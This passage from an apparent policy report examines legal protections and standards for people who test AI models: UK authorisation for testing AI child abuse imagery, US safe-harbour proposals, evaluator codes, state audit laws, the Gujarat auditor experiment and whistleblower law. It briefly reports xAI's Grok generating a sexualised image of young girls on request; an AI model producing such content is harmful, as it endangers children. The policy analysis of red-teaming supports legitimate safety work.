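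The case for checking people in advance is strongest for the model version with few safeguards, because someone who uses it to learn how to make a pathogen keeps that knowledge after the developer closes the account. The case is much weaker for the version sold to the public, since anyone with an account can already type the same prompts.

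## State-authorised testing for AI-generated child abuse imagery

Testing whether an AI model will produce child sexual abuse imagery is legally risky because making or possessing such an image is generally a crime in itself. The Belgian and Portuguese rules don't suit this testing, since they are based on the assumption that a careful tester can prove a flaw without doing much harm. In 2026 British ministers gained the power to authorise this testing in advance. In the United States, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, has asked Congress for a legal safe harbour.

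### Why good faith is not enough

The most direct way to learn whether a model's safeguards work is to try to defeat them, but a tester who succeeds has made an illegal image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child abuse imagery online and gets it removed, warned in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that people who test AI products could commit an offence by inadvertently creating such an image.

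The usual steps of coordinated disclosure add to a researcher's legal risk, because saving the output as evidence may count as possession and sending it to the developer may count as distribution.

Developers also take a risk if they release a model without testing it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that providing a model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk over what users make with it.

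Lawmakers have good reasons not to relax the ban for everyone. The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that AI-generated imagery often shows real children, including existing victims, and that offenders use it for grooming and blackmail. More of this imagery could also make it harder for investigators to identify children who need help.

### The figures behind the British law

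The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced the testing scheme on 12 November 2025, alongside new figures from the Internet Watch Foundation.

| AI-generated material found by the Foundation | January–October 2024 | January–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Webpages on which it took action | 199 | 426 |
| Images and videos | 6,459 | 5,560 |
| Images and videos in the most severe legal category | 2,621 | 3,086 |
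| Images of children aged two or under | 5 | 92 |

The government led with the figure in the first row, saying that reports had more than doubled. But each report covers one webpage, which may hold one image or hundreds, and the number of images and videos fell by about 14%. The rise in severity is better evidence that the problem was getting worse.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) counts 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the charity assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025.

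None of these figures measures how many images better testing would have prevented. Tech Policy Press reports that many of the images come from open-source models whose training data contained images of real abuse. A company cannot prevent those images by testing its own commercial product, but it can stop that product from becoming another source.

### Who can be authorised, and for what

The government introduced the scheme as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in spring 2026. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Their testing must aim to find out whether a technology was built or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to do so.

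The UK Government said the technology secretary and the home secretary would designate testers, and gave AI developers and child protection charities as examples. The act does not require testers to have a particular qualification, nationality or professional membership, so ministers could also authorise a university laboratory or an individual. In this respect it is more flexible than the plan to protect only accredited security researchers.

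The defence can cover a long list of offences:

| Material | Acts the defence can cover in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs of children, including realistic AI images | Making, distributing and possessing |
| Other prohibited images of children | Possessing |
| Models built or adapted to make child abuse imagery | Making, adapting, possessing and supplying |
| Guides to abusing children | Possessing |
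| Intimate images of adults | Sharing real ones, and creating or requesting fake ones |
| Extreme pornography, and pornographic images of strangulation | Possessing, and for strangulation also publishing |

The list also includes publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages over a public network, and there are similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

The list omits two of the act's new pornography offences. One covers images of sex between relatives, and the other covers realistic images in which someone appears to be under 16. An AI-generated image could fall under either. Unless ministers add the offence to the list, an authorised tester charged with possessing such an image would have to prove a "legitimate reason" for having it. Parliament was evidently willing to let courts judge people's reasons for possessing some of this material.

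The Computer Misuse Act is not on the list either. The defence also applies only to crimes, so an authorised charity that tested a chatbot against the developer's wishes could still lose its account or be sued for breach of contract.

### Safeguards and penalties

Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who presented the amendment, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament. These were to protect sensitive data and the wellbeing of researchers who might see illegal images, and to prevent those images from leaking. The government planned to ask experts in AI and child safety to help design the safeguards.

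The act allows regulations that let ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, change, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may also create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions.

The regulations will need to specify whether a tester who breaks a condition loses the defence. If every breach removed the defence, a laboratory that filed a report late could in theory face the same charge as an offender. The American copyright exemption had a similar weakness until 2021. Fining testers for minor breaches and removing the defence only for serious ones would hold them to account without deterring careful organisations.

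### What is in force

The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but nobody is protected until ministers use it. The government does not appear to have made the regulations or authorised any testers by early December 2026. If it has not, a developer that tests its model directly still faces the legal risk that the government described a year earlier.

As of August 2026, the new offence of making or possessing a model designed for abuse imagery also had no start date. The UK Government says the offence will target offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers. Once it takes effect, organisations examining these models will have more need of the testing defence, though the act also gives a defence to anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

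Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on who receives an authorisation. The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that ministers may need to approve new testers quickly, and that choosing them is "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The amendment replaced a narrower power that covered only testing models built for abuse imagery and required regulations to specify any outside tester. Ministers can now choose testers with less public scrutiny than the original bill required. According to the Scottish Parliament (2026), one of its committees decided in January to send the Scottish and UK governments questions about the power.

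### The American position

American developers, including OpenAI, face much the same obstacle, but the law is less clear than in Britain. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, explains that the US Constitution limits prosecutions over computer-generated images. Some wholly invented images may therefore be legal, but a tester can't know beforehand whether a model's output will be.

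Pfefferkorn renewed her call for a safe harbor in January 2026, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. In late December, Grok had generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. In a *New York Times* article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argued that current law does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this scares companies away from rigorous testing.

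Fear of prosecution is a plausible reason for a company not to test, but it is also a convenient excuse. Pfefferkorn herself wrote that companies such as xAI could do more. A safe harbor would remove the excuse but would not make a reluctant company test.

Pfefferkorn compared the problem to the one that security researchers faced before the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, Newser reports. The comparison supports acting before the next scandal, but the policy would be a poor model because it doesn't bind courts or state prosecutors. A company's lawyers would be unlikely to let staff deliberately create abuse imagery with only a policy like that to protect them. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a law instead, starting with immediate hearings.

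A federal law would fill the gap left by state exemptions such as Arkansas's, but Congress would have to decide whom to protect. In Newser's summary, Pfefferkorn's proposed law would protect developers who test their own models. The law would need wider wording to cover academics who test someone else's model.

### Whether the material justifies authorisation in advance

The best argument for checking testers beforehand is that a court would struggle to tell a tester from an offender afterwards. A person who wants abuse imagery has it as soon as the model produces it. An offender could write a research plan, keep a log and claim to be testing, and there might be no later conduct to disprove the claim. By contrast, someone who gets weapon-making instructions from a chatbot still has to act on them to hurt anyone, and someone who breaks into a database usually reveals their intent by copying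 records or demanding money.

If a tester's computer leaks an image of a real child, nobody can reliably recall the copies. It is therefore more useful for an official to inspect an organisation's storage and deletion procedures before it creates any images than to punish the organisation after a leak.

The argument that few people have a legitimate reason to do this work is less convincing, because there are few testers partly as a result of the law keeping people out. The Internet Watch Foundation is one of only a few organisations in the world licensed to search actively for abuse material, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). Even with legal protection, the number of testers would probably stay small, since the work is distressing and needs secure facilities. A short list of authorised testers would therefore exclude fewer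 willing people than a short list of security researchers.

Authorisation also affects the credibility of findings more here than in other fields. A developer can normally check a stranger's report by running the same prompts, and other researchers can repeat the test once it is public. In this field, unauthorised researchers can't lawfully repeat the test, and publishing a working method would help offenders, so readers have to rely more on who did the work. Authorisation shows that ministers trusted the tester, but not that the result is right, so it would help to have a second authorised organisation repeat important tests.

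These arguments justify approval before the work starts, but they don't justify requiring a particular credential. Ministers could approve anyone with a sound plan, secure equipment and a good reason.

Approval in advance cannot help people who find a problem by accident. A teacher who tries an image generator for an art lesson might get an illegal picture she never asked for. If she fears prosecution, she may close the page and tell nobody, leaving the developer unaware of the fault. A rule based on conduct would help her more, such as one that protects people who keep no copy and report the problem promptly. The act already gives a similar defence to people who receive a model built to make abuse imagery without requesting it, if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time.

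### Other dangerous tests

The case for approval in advance depends on what a tester could do with the output and whether other people can check the result.

| Subject of the test | Danger from the output | Who can check the result | Case for approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse imagery | The image is harmful and illegal in itself | Other authorised testers | Strong |
| Instructions for making a pathogen | The tester keeps the knowledge | People trusted with the details | Strong for models with few safeguards, weaker for public ones |
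| Software that exploits a security flaw | Attackers could use it until owners fix the flaw | Other security researchers | Weak |
| Fake intimate images of adults | Little, if the adult shown has agreed to the test | Anyone with the same agreement | Weak |
| Wrong medical doses or racial bias | Almost none | Anyone with an account | None |

Dangerous biology is the closest parallel to abuse imagery, but a person who asks a chatbot a forbidden question about a virus does not usually commit a crime by receiving the answer. Testers in that field therefore need permission from the developer more than they need immunity from prosecution. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the latest models for serious risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

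The British list of offences is arguably broader than the argument supports. A researcher can work with a consenting volunteer to test whether a model makes fake nude images of adults. Authorisation may still be useful for such work, but officials should not treat it as the only legitimate route.

### The risk of leaving testing to a few

Critics can fairly object that designation would leave testing to the products' own developers and a few government-approved charities. A developer has a reason to report that its safeguards work. A charity may be more independent, but it could hesitate to criticise ministers who can withdraw its authorisation. The Internet Watch Foundation also collects membership fees from technology companies, so it would need to explain how it handles conflicts of interest.

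Ministers could answer much of this objection in the regulations. Under the act they may, but need not, publish the selection criteria and the names of authorised testers, give reasons for refusals, allow appeals, and reduce the fees for universities and small charities.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, says it is ready to test models, but it wants the government to require testing rather than only permit it. Developers would have to show, before release, that nobody can adapt their systems to make abuse imagery. The NSPCC, another child protection charity, also wants compulsory testing, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025). Unlike a legal defence, a duty to test would apply to companies that would rather not know what their models can produce. It would help outsiders only if the developer had to let one of them carry out or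 check the test.

An authorised tester may still depend on the developer for access. The AI Security Institute has government backing and long-standing relationships with the leading companies, yet in September 2026 it reported that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. A small charity with a minister's authorisation would have less influence than the institute.

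## Codes and standards for AI evaluators, and whether they make findings credible

A law that protects testers who follow a professional code needs a code to refer to. AI testing has several candidates, but no single body admits AI testers, checks their work and disciplines them, as a bar association does for lawyers. Some American states now require or recognise outside AI audits, so their legislators have had to describe a qualified auditor without an established profession to draw on. Even an established profession may not be enough to make findings credible. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors had qualifications and could lose their licences, yet many filed false reports when the factories they audited chose and paid them.

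### The existing codes and standards

The ACM, an association of computing professionals, and the IEEE, an association of engineers, each have a general code of ethics. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard called AEF-1 for independent evaluations. AVERI, a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for audits of AI companies. In Britain, a government-backed consortium plans a code for people who check AI systems professionally. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their use of AI.

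| Code or standard | Author | Whom it binds | Who checks | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM and IEEE codes of ethics | The two associations | Their members | An ethics committee, usually after a complaint | At worst, expulsion |
| AEF-1 | Members of the AI Evaluator Forum | Organisations that adopt it | Mainly readers, using what the evaluator discloses | Probably a loss of reputation |
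| AI Assurance Levels | Brundage and more than 30 co-authors | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | None |
| British code for AI assurance | The consortium | People who choose to register | Depends on the planned registration process | Possibly removal from the register |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standards bodies ISO and IEC | Organisations that want a certificate | Certification companies | Loss of the certificate |

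### The general computing codes

The ACM's code, last revised in 2018, deals directly with uninvited testing. Under it, members should not enter other people's systems unless they reasonably believe the owner would authorise it or have a compelling belief that it serves the public good. A member who got a chatbot to reveal one customer's record in order to prove a leak could rely on the second ground. The IEEE's code is more general. Under it, members should put public safety first and disclose dangers promptly.

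Expulsion from either association does a tester little harm, because nobody needs to be a member to work in computing. The codes also contain no instructions for testing an AI model, such as how many times to repeat a prompt. A court could use the codes to judge whether a member behaved responsibly, but they would hardly help a reader decide whether the member's finding was right.

### AEF-1

AEF-1 is more useful for that purpose because it was written for AI evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. Evaluators must be able to ask the model any question and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They need enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests, and they must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

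SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people to cause biological harm, helped to write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies each part:

- **Access.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. Its public report lists the versions it received and warns readers if the access was inadequate.
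- **Independence.** SecureBio sometimes takes money from companies to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result. It discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, and gives no developer control over its work.
- **Disclosure.** SecureBio publishes its results with the tools and settings it used. Developers can read the report in advance and ask it to remove confidential business information, but cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds dangerous biological details and tells readers whether any omission materially affects the conclusions.

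SecureBio has added some rules of its own. It keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the questions its developer could have seen may have trained on them.

These practices give readers good reasons to believe a finding and help them recognize when to doubt it. But SecureBio is describing its own conduct, and it mentions no outside body that checks whether forum members follow AEF-1. Readers can notice a missing funding statement, but they cannot see whether an evaluator softened a conclusion to keep a client.

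Legislators could protect any evaluation that meets the AEF-1 standard, whoever carries it out. A pharmacist who tests a chatbot's dosing advice could meet much of the standard without a credential. Her ordinary account lets her ask what she likes, she has no deadline, and nobody else controls her conclusions. But she could not get a version of the chatbot without safeguards, and the developer could close her account before she finished.

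Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes that evaluators already have enough access. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. They found a similar division of work among governments. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

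If the law protected only evaluations that met every part of AEF-1, a developer could remove a tester's protection by limiting access. It would be fairer to require testers to state what access they had and how it limits their conclusions, as SecureBio does, because any tester can do that.

Government institutes are also writing guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) advises third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. How much evaluators should publish is unsettled. UK AISI describes a Canadian contribution in favor of maximum transparency, except for sensitive material such as chemical weapons data and jailbreak details. A law that protected only fully reproducible reports would conflict with that advice.

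### AVERI's levels of audit

AVERI wants auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI's founders complain that nobody requires AI companies to test their models or report the results according to a particular standard. Brundage compared AI with vacuum cleaners, which contain batteries that independent laboratories test for fire risk.

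*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and others, proposes that auditors use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security. They would also examine how the company uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. Four AI Assurance Levels would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, with the first as the baseline for all developers of the most advanced models. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, the first level roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders do limited testing with restricted access, and the fourth would be "treaty-grade".

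The levels would make audits easier to compare, because a company could not present a short test with restricted access as equivalent to a long investigation of its internal records. But they describe the depth of the audit, so a reader would still need a reason to trust the auditor. An uninvited tester could not carry out such an audit, because it depends on information that only the company can provide.

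AVERI's funders have some interest in the outcome. According to The Decoder, they include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that would benefit from better evidence about risk, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage said the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

### Britain's planned profession

The British government wants to create an AI assurance profession, meaning people who check whether AI systems work as their makers claim. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, considered three ways to guarantee the quality of their work. The government decided it was too early to certify assurance companies because, according to the roadmap, the market is too young to "develop generalisable requirements" for certifying organisations by their practices and skills (quoted by the law firm Wiggin,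 2025).

The government chose to begin with a consortium of professional and standards bodies. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* says the consortium's first-year work would include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assurance providers need from developers. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says the plans also include a registration process.

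Registration could make the code enforceable if someone investigates complaints and can remove people from the register. Because registration is voluntary, a person who is removed could keep working, but would lose more if customers or legislators came to expect registration. The government reportedly plans to protect only researchers accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and the roadmap's caution is also a good argument against extending that plan to AI testers.

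### Certificates and international standards

Training companies sell certificates in AI red-teaming. Candidates earn the SecOps Group's Certified AI/ML Pentester, for example, by passing a practical exam. Passing is reasonable evidence that a person can attack an AI application, but little evidence of whether they will report honestly or handle other people's data with care.

ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, comes closer to combining a credential with an enforceable code. It offers an AI audit credential to people who already hold certain audit qualifications and can discipline those who break its code of ethics. Many good red-teamers could not apply because they have never worked as auditors.

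An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a system for managing AI, with policies, responsibilities and reviews, but not that a particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the companies that issue these certificates. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has been preparing to accredit those companies, which would add a second layer of checking. ISO and IEC have also been drafting a specification for red-teaming, which would be more relevant to testers.

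### How state laws describe a qualified auditor

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The requirement, in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538), applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

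The act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm that hires such experts could qualify, while an expert who has always worked alone might not, because the act does not mention experience as an expert. The act requires no licence, degree or membership of a professional body and, unlike the EU's code of practice, does not suggest qualifications for the people who do the work.

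Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the act does not list. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, object that the act describes a profession that does not exist. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, already supplies the structure. The standard distinguishes between the party responsible for the system, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the audit, the practitioner who gives an independent opinion and the people who rely on that opinion. BABL AI sells AI audits and would benefit if legislators agreed. The standard would help organise an audit, but someone would still have to decide how to measure whether a model can help make a weapon.

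The act's independence rules are fairly strict about financial ties. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The rules are loose about selection, however, because the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can decide whether to hire the same auditor next year.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The report must name the staff involved, explain the methods, describe any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Readers can then learn more from the report than from a credential, unless the redactions remove too much.

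The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. An auditor could therefore truthfully approve a company that had followed a weak framework. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, so punishment would depend on other laws, such as those on fraud.

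Other legislators have preferred to let a public agency approve evaluators, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) show in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

| Law or bill | Who may act as an auditor or verifier | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Yes, every year, for the largest developers |
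| California SB 813 | Organisations that show a state agency their expertise, independence and documented methods | No |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors on a state register, by 2029 | No, the law regulates auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five organisations that the state selects for a pilot | No |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Holders of a licence that the state can revoke if they lose their independence or their methods become obsolete | No |
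| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed, federal) | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department | Yes, every six months, for very large developers |

California's governor signed both laws in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that the register will come with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to set standards for AI audits and write procedures for suspending or removing auditors, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The law as passed assigns the designation of organisations to an existing agency.

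These measures help developers identify whom they can hire, but do little for people who test without an invitation. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the disclose.io project, reviewed ten state bills, four of them already law. The bills impose no liability on researchers, but they also give no safe harbor to people who use advanced models for good-faith, authorized security research. The review also warns that a developer with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks has another reason to refuse a researcher's request when its purpose is unclear.

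The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would shield licensed verification organisations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That could help an auditor publish a damaging conclusion without fear of being sued. But a licensed organisation would normally already have a contract with the developer, and the draft would not protect the pharmacist, who has no contract.

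### The Gujarat experiment

All these schemes assume that suitable evaluators will report honestly. The best evidence on that point comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test what happens when it changes how auditors are chosen, paid and checked.

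From 1996, factories in Gujarat with high potential for pollution had to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditors had to meet conditions like those in many licensing proposals. Each team needed four members with degrees in relevant sciences or engineering, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification if the regulator found its reports inaccurate.

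A factory could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while a proper audit of a typical factory cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

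1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, and did not announce their visits.
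4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups. The percentages below are rounded from their statistical estimates for all pollutants combined.

| | Old rules | New rules |
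|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Colleges' readings within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, false reporting was clearest for airborne particles. Auditors reported that only 7% of the factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously low.

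Factories under the new rules also polluted less, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their water pollution. The factories probably expected the regulator to act on reports it could believe. The regulator later adopted much of the scheme. It approved changes in 2012, including random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks, and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programmes.

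### Why the choice of evaluator can matter more than the licence

Every auditor in the experiment had the same certification, so a difference in licensing cannot explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both the old rules and the new ones, which stopped factories from choosing their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two sets of rules, those taken under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance.

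The comparison within firms is less certain when it also accounts for the colleges' measurements. The estimate still points the same way but could be due to chance. Other parts of the study provide stronger evidence that the new rules improved honesty overall.

The experiment did not include unlicensed auditors, who might have done worse, so it does not show that licences are useless. It also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Re-checks also seem to have worked on their own, since auditors who had recently been through one reported more accurately at factories under the old rules.

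The Illinois act's most important similarity to Gujarat's old system is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The act bans payment by results, but an auditor could still hope to be hired again the next year. Unlike the Illinois act, Gujarat's system required factories to change auditors after three years, and auditors still did not report honestly.

Voluntary AI testing gives developers even more influence. Kalkar and colleagues say the leading companies largely decide what outsiders test, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the companies' industry body, describes outside assessments as something its members use "where appropriate". In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues report that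 disputes over publication already threaten the evaluators' independence.

One proposal would copy part of the Gujarat scheme. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that AI developers pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the first contributors. An evaluator would then depend less on any one developer. But in Gujarat the audited companies did not choose the auditors or the factories each auditor visited. If an industry body ran the fund and picked the evaluators, lenient ones might still get more work.

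### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Pollution is easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard ways to take a sample, so a large gap between two readings was good evidence of a false report. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a model can answer the same question differently because of its version, its settings or chance. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree. This counts against simple versions of Fathom's own proposal for verification organisations. Re-checking a result would require the same model version and enough repetitions to tell a false report from ordinary variation.

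Random assignment also needs enough evaluators who can do the same work. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms and more offers than it needed. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of AI evaluators as small and closely connected with developers' staff. A scheme that assigned a biosecurity specialist to a test of cyberattacks would produce an independent report of little value.

Even with central payment, honest evaluators who share developers' friends and assumptions could still overlook the same risks. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that neither credentials nor separate organisations are enough to prevent bias. Their employers work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in how lawmakers design the system, but honest forensic experts have had a similar problem with seeing what they expected to see.

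The experiment is least relevant to people who test without an invitation, such as the pharmacist, who has no client to please. An unpaid tester may have the opposite incentive, because a dramatic flaw attracts more attention than a safe result. Random assignment could not correct for that, but someone else could check the finding by repeating the test.

### What standards can still do

Supporters of professional standards can reply that the experiment depended on such standards. The colleges could expose false readings only because everyone measured the same pollutants in the same way and used the same reporting format. AI evaluators often lack shared methods and formats. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, said that companies that write and grade their own tests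 can produce biased results and limit standardisation. Without a common method, a regulator who receives two conflicting reports cannot easily tell whether one evaluator was careless or they tested different things.

This is a strong argument for standards on methods and reporting. It supports AEF-1's disclosure rules and the Illinois act's audit report requirements more than it supports a list of approved people. Testers can follow such rules without a professional title.

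A profession can also punish misconduct. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification, and fear of that may have made the re-checks more effective. A volunteer who invents a result has no licence to lose. But the threat of decertification had little effect under the old rules, when the regulator barely reviewed the reports. Professional discipline works only if someone is likely to discover the misconduct, so a licensing body for AI evaluators would need the money and access to repeat some of their tests.

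In audits that the law requires, regulators rely on the auditor's judgement about confidential material that the public cannot check. There is a good case for regulators to demand competence and also to assign the auditor and repeat part of the work. For tests of public products, a reporting standard would do more good than a licence. Legislators could protect people who record their work well enough for someone else to repeat it, with an exception for dangerous details that only a trusted recipient should see.

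## Employees: professional codes and whistleblower law

People who test AI systems for the company that builds them have permission to do the work, so their main risk is losing their jobs over what they find or refuse to do. American courts have sometimes protected employees who followed a professional code against their employer's wishes. Under newer whistleblower laws, protection depends on the employee's role, what the employee believed and whom the employee told, rather than on credentials.

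In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the confidentiality agreements that kept them quiet. They also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

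### At-will employment and the public-policy exception

Most American employees work "at will", which means either side can end the job at any time, for any reason or none. New York's highest court adopted this rule in 1895, in a case reprinted in Cardozo School of Law's *Case Sequence* (2019).

Courts in many states have since added a public-policy exception, which lets employees sue if they were fired for a reason that offends an important public interest. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey cited examples from other states, including workers fired for serving on a jury or refusing to lie to a legislative committee. The case is harder when an employee refuses to do something legal that their profession's code forbids.

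### The doctor who cited the Hippocratic oath

Grace Pierce, a physician, ran a section of medical research at the drug company Ortho. In 1975 she was the only doctor on a team developing a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months, but the others then decided to go ahead with the original, apparently on instructions from the marketing division.

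Pierce objected that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath, and her supervisor took her off the project. She resigned after a meeting that left her expecting a demotion, but the court assumed in her favour that Ortho had ended her employment over the dispute.

The Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted that professionals must follow their profession's recognised code as well as the law, and that a code can sometimes express public policy. A code that served only the profession's own interests probably would not qualify as an expression of public policy.

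Pierce still lost because the court thought the oath's promise to "never do harm to anyone" was too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. Ortho could not test the drug on people without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial, not dangerous. The judges predicted chaos if a single doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether a project continued.

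Justice Pashman dissented and cited more detailed codes. One was the 1975 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, under which doctors should not take part in research on people unless they believed the hazards were predictable. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of these codes. A specific rule might have helped her, but she would still have had to explain why it applied before any patient took the drug.

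An AI researcher who refused to help train a model because its risks were uncertain would have much the same problem. Experts disagree about many of those risks, and a court would be reluctant to let one employee decide the question for the company.

### The accountant who would not invent benefits

Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant at the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, objected to several of the company's accounting practices. She testified that her supervisor then told her to find concrete benefits in a proposed merger with two sister insurers or lose her job. She found none, because both were insolvent. The company dismissed her in February 1991, citing a restructuring.

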